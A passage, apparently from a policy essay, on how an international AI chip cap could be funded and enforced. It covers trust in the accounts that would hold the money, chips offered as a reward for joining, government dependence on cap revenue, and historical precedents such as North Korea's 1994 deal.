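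A national treasury could hold the money most easily, but its government could stop the payments in any dispute. The World Bank already acts as trustee for several climate funds and could do the same here. But Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, so China might not trust an account in dollars or euros. Splitting the money among accounts in several countries, and releasing it based only on the inspectors' findings, would reduce this risk, but each host country could still seize the money in its account.

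### Chips as a reward

Few proposals link limits on computing to sharing the benefits. Belfield's plan comes closest, offering access to chips as the reward for joining. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an International AI Agency would both check that members follow safety rules and promote research, access and the sharing of benefits. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import state-of-the-art chips. Within each country, only companies that accepted oversight could gather enough chips for a leading training run.

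The reward is credible because few companies would have to cooperate to withhold it. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The plan doesn't cap output, however. Under a cap, if members received 200,000 chips a year at cost, other buyers would go without those chips and the scheme would give up $5 billion in rent.

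Chips have some advantages over cash. A legislature might approve chip sales to a poor country more readily than payments, and hospitals and universities there would get computing power they could not otherwise afford. But the recipients could resell the chips, and a country that left the agreement would keep those it had already received.

Events in 2026 also raise doubts about how much chip access is worth to China, the country that matters most. The US offered China H200s and Chinese companies wanted them, but the Chinese government kept nearly all of them out to reduce its dependence on American technology. Those were older chips from a rival that could cut off supply at any time, and a treaty might offer better terms. Still, the refusal is fairly strong evidence that a government can turn down chips its own companies want.

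### Revenue dependence, threats and rivals

A government that came to rely on $250 billion a year would have a financial interest in the size of the cap, and would gain from loosening it under a fixed charge per chip but from tightening it under quota auctions. Suppose again that the elasticity is 1. With a charge of $15,000 per chip, raising the cap from 10 million to 12 million chips would increase revenue from $150 billion to $180 billion, although the total rent would fall from $250 billion to $180 billion. A government that auctioned quotas would lose $70 billion from the same change. If it tightened the cap to 8 million instead, the price would rise to $75,000 per chip and its revenue to $320 billion.

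Neither government would be eager to end the cap if it proved unnecessary. American states faced a similar conflict after the tobacco companies agreed to pay them billions of dollars a year. In 2003, an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond, and the company warned that it might miss a payment to the states. Attorneys general from more than thirty states then asked the court to reduce the bond.

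The American chip charge is weaker evidence that revenue leads governments to loosen controls. Washington relaxed its ban on H200s in exchange for a quarter of their value, and Trump called the arrangement "a very good deal", according to KBS's *Trump Imposes 25% Tariff on Imports of Some AI Chips*. But Nvidia had lobbied for the change for months, and officials also argued that it would strengthen American technology. The administration never allowed sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, though a share of those sales would presumably have been worth much more.

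Governments could give control of the cap to a body with no claim on the revenue, and let the cap lapse after a few years unless members renewed it. They could also keep the revenue out of the budget by dividing it equally among residents, though residents would then lose that income if the cap ended.

If payments depend on what a country would gain by leaving, countries will try to look more tempted to leave. A country that raised its payment by $5 billion a year by spending $10 billion on a chip plant would recover the money in two years without making any chips. Members could prevent this by basing payments on population or on output before a past date, but a fixed formula might underpay a country that was genuinely about to leave.

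North Korea is the usual warning about paying for compliance. It agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed. The payments delayed the part of the program that inspectors could see, but apparently did little to slow the rest.

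Rivals may also refuse to fund each other. Congress would probably not vote to send China $50 billion a year. The United States set a partial precedent between 1993 and 2013, when it paid about $17 billion for fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium. But Russia was then poor and on fairly good terms with the United States, and American power plants used the fuel.

Giving a rival country a share of the quota instead of cash could avoid a vote on foreign payments. With 20 percent of the quota, China could make 2 million chips a year and collect $50 billion in rent, which would not appear in any budget as aid. But China would then have the plants to make those chips, and could use them to make more if it left the agreement.
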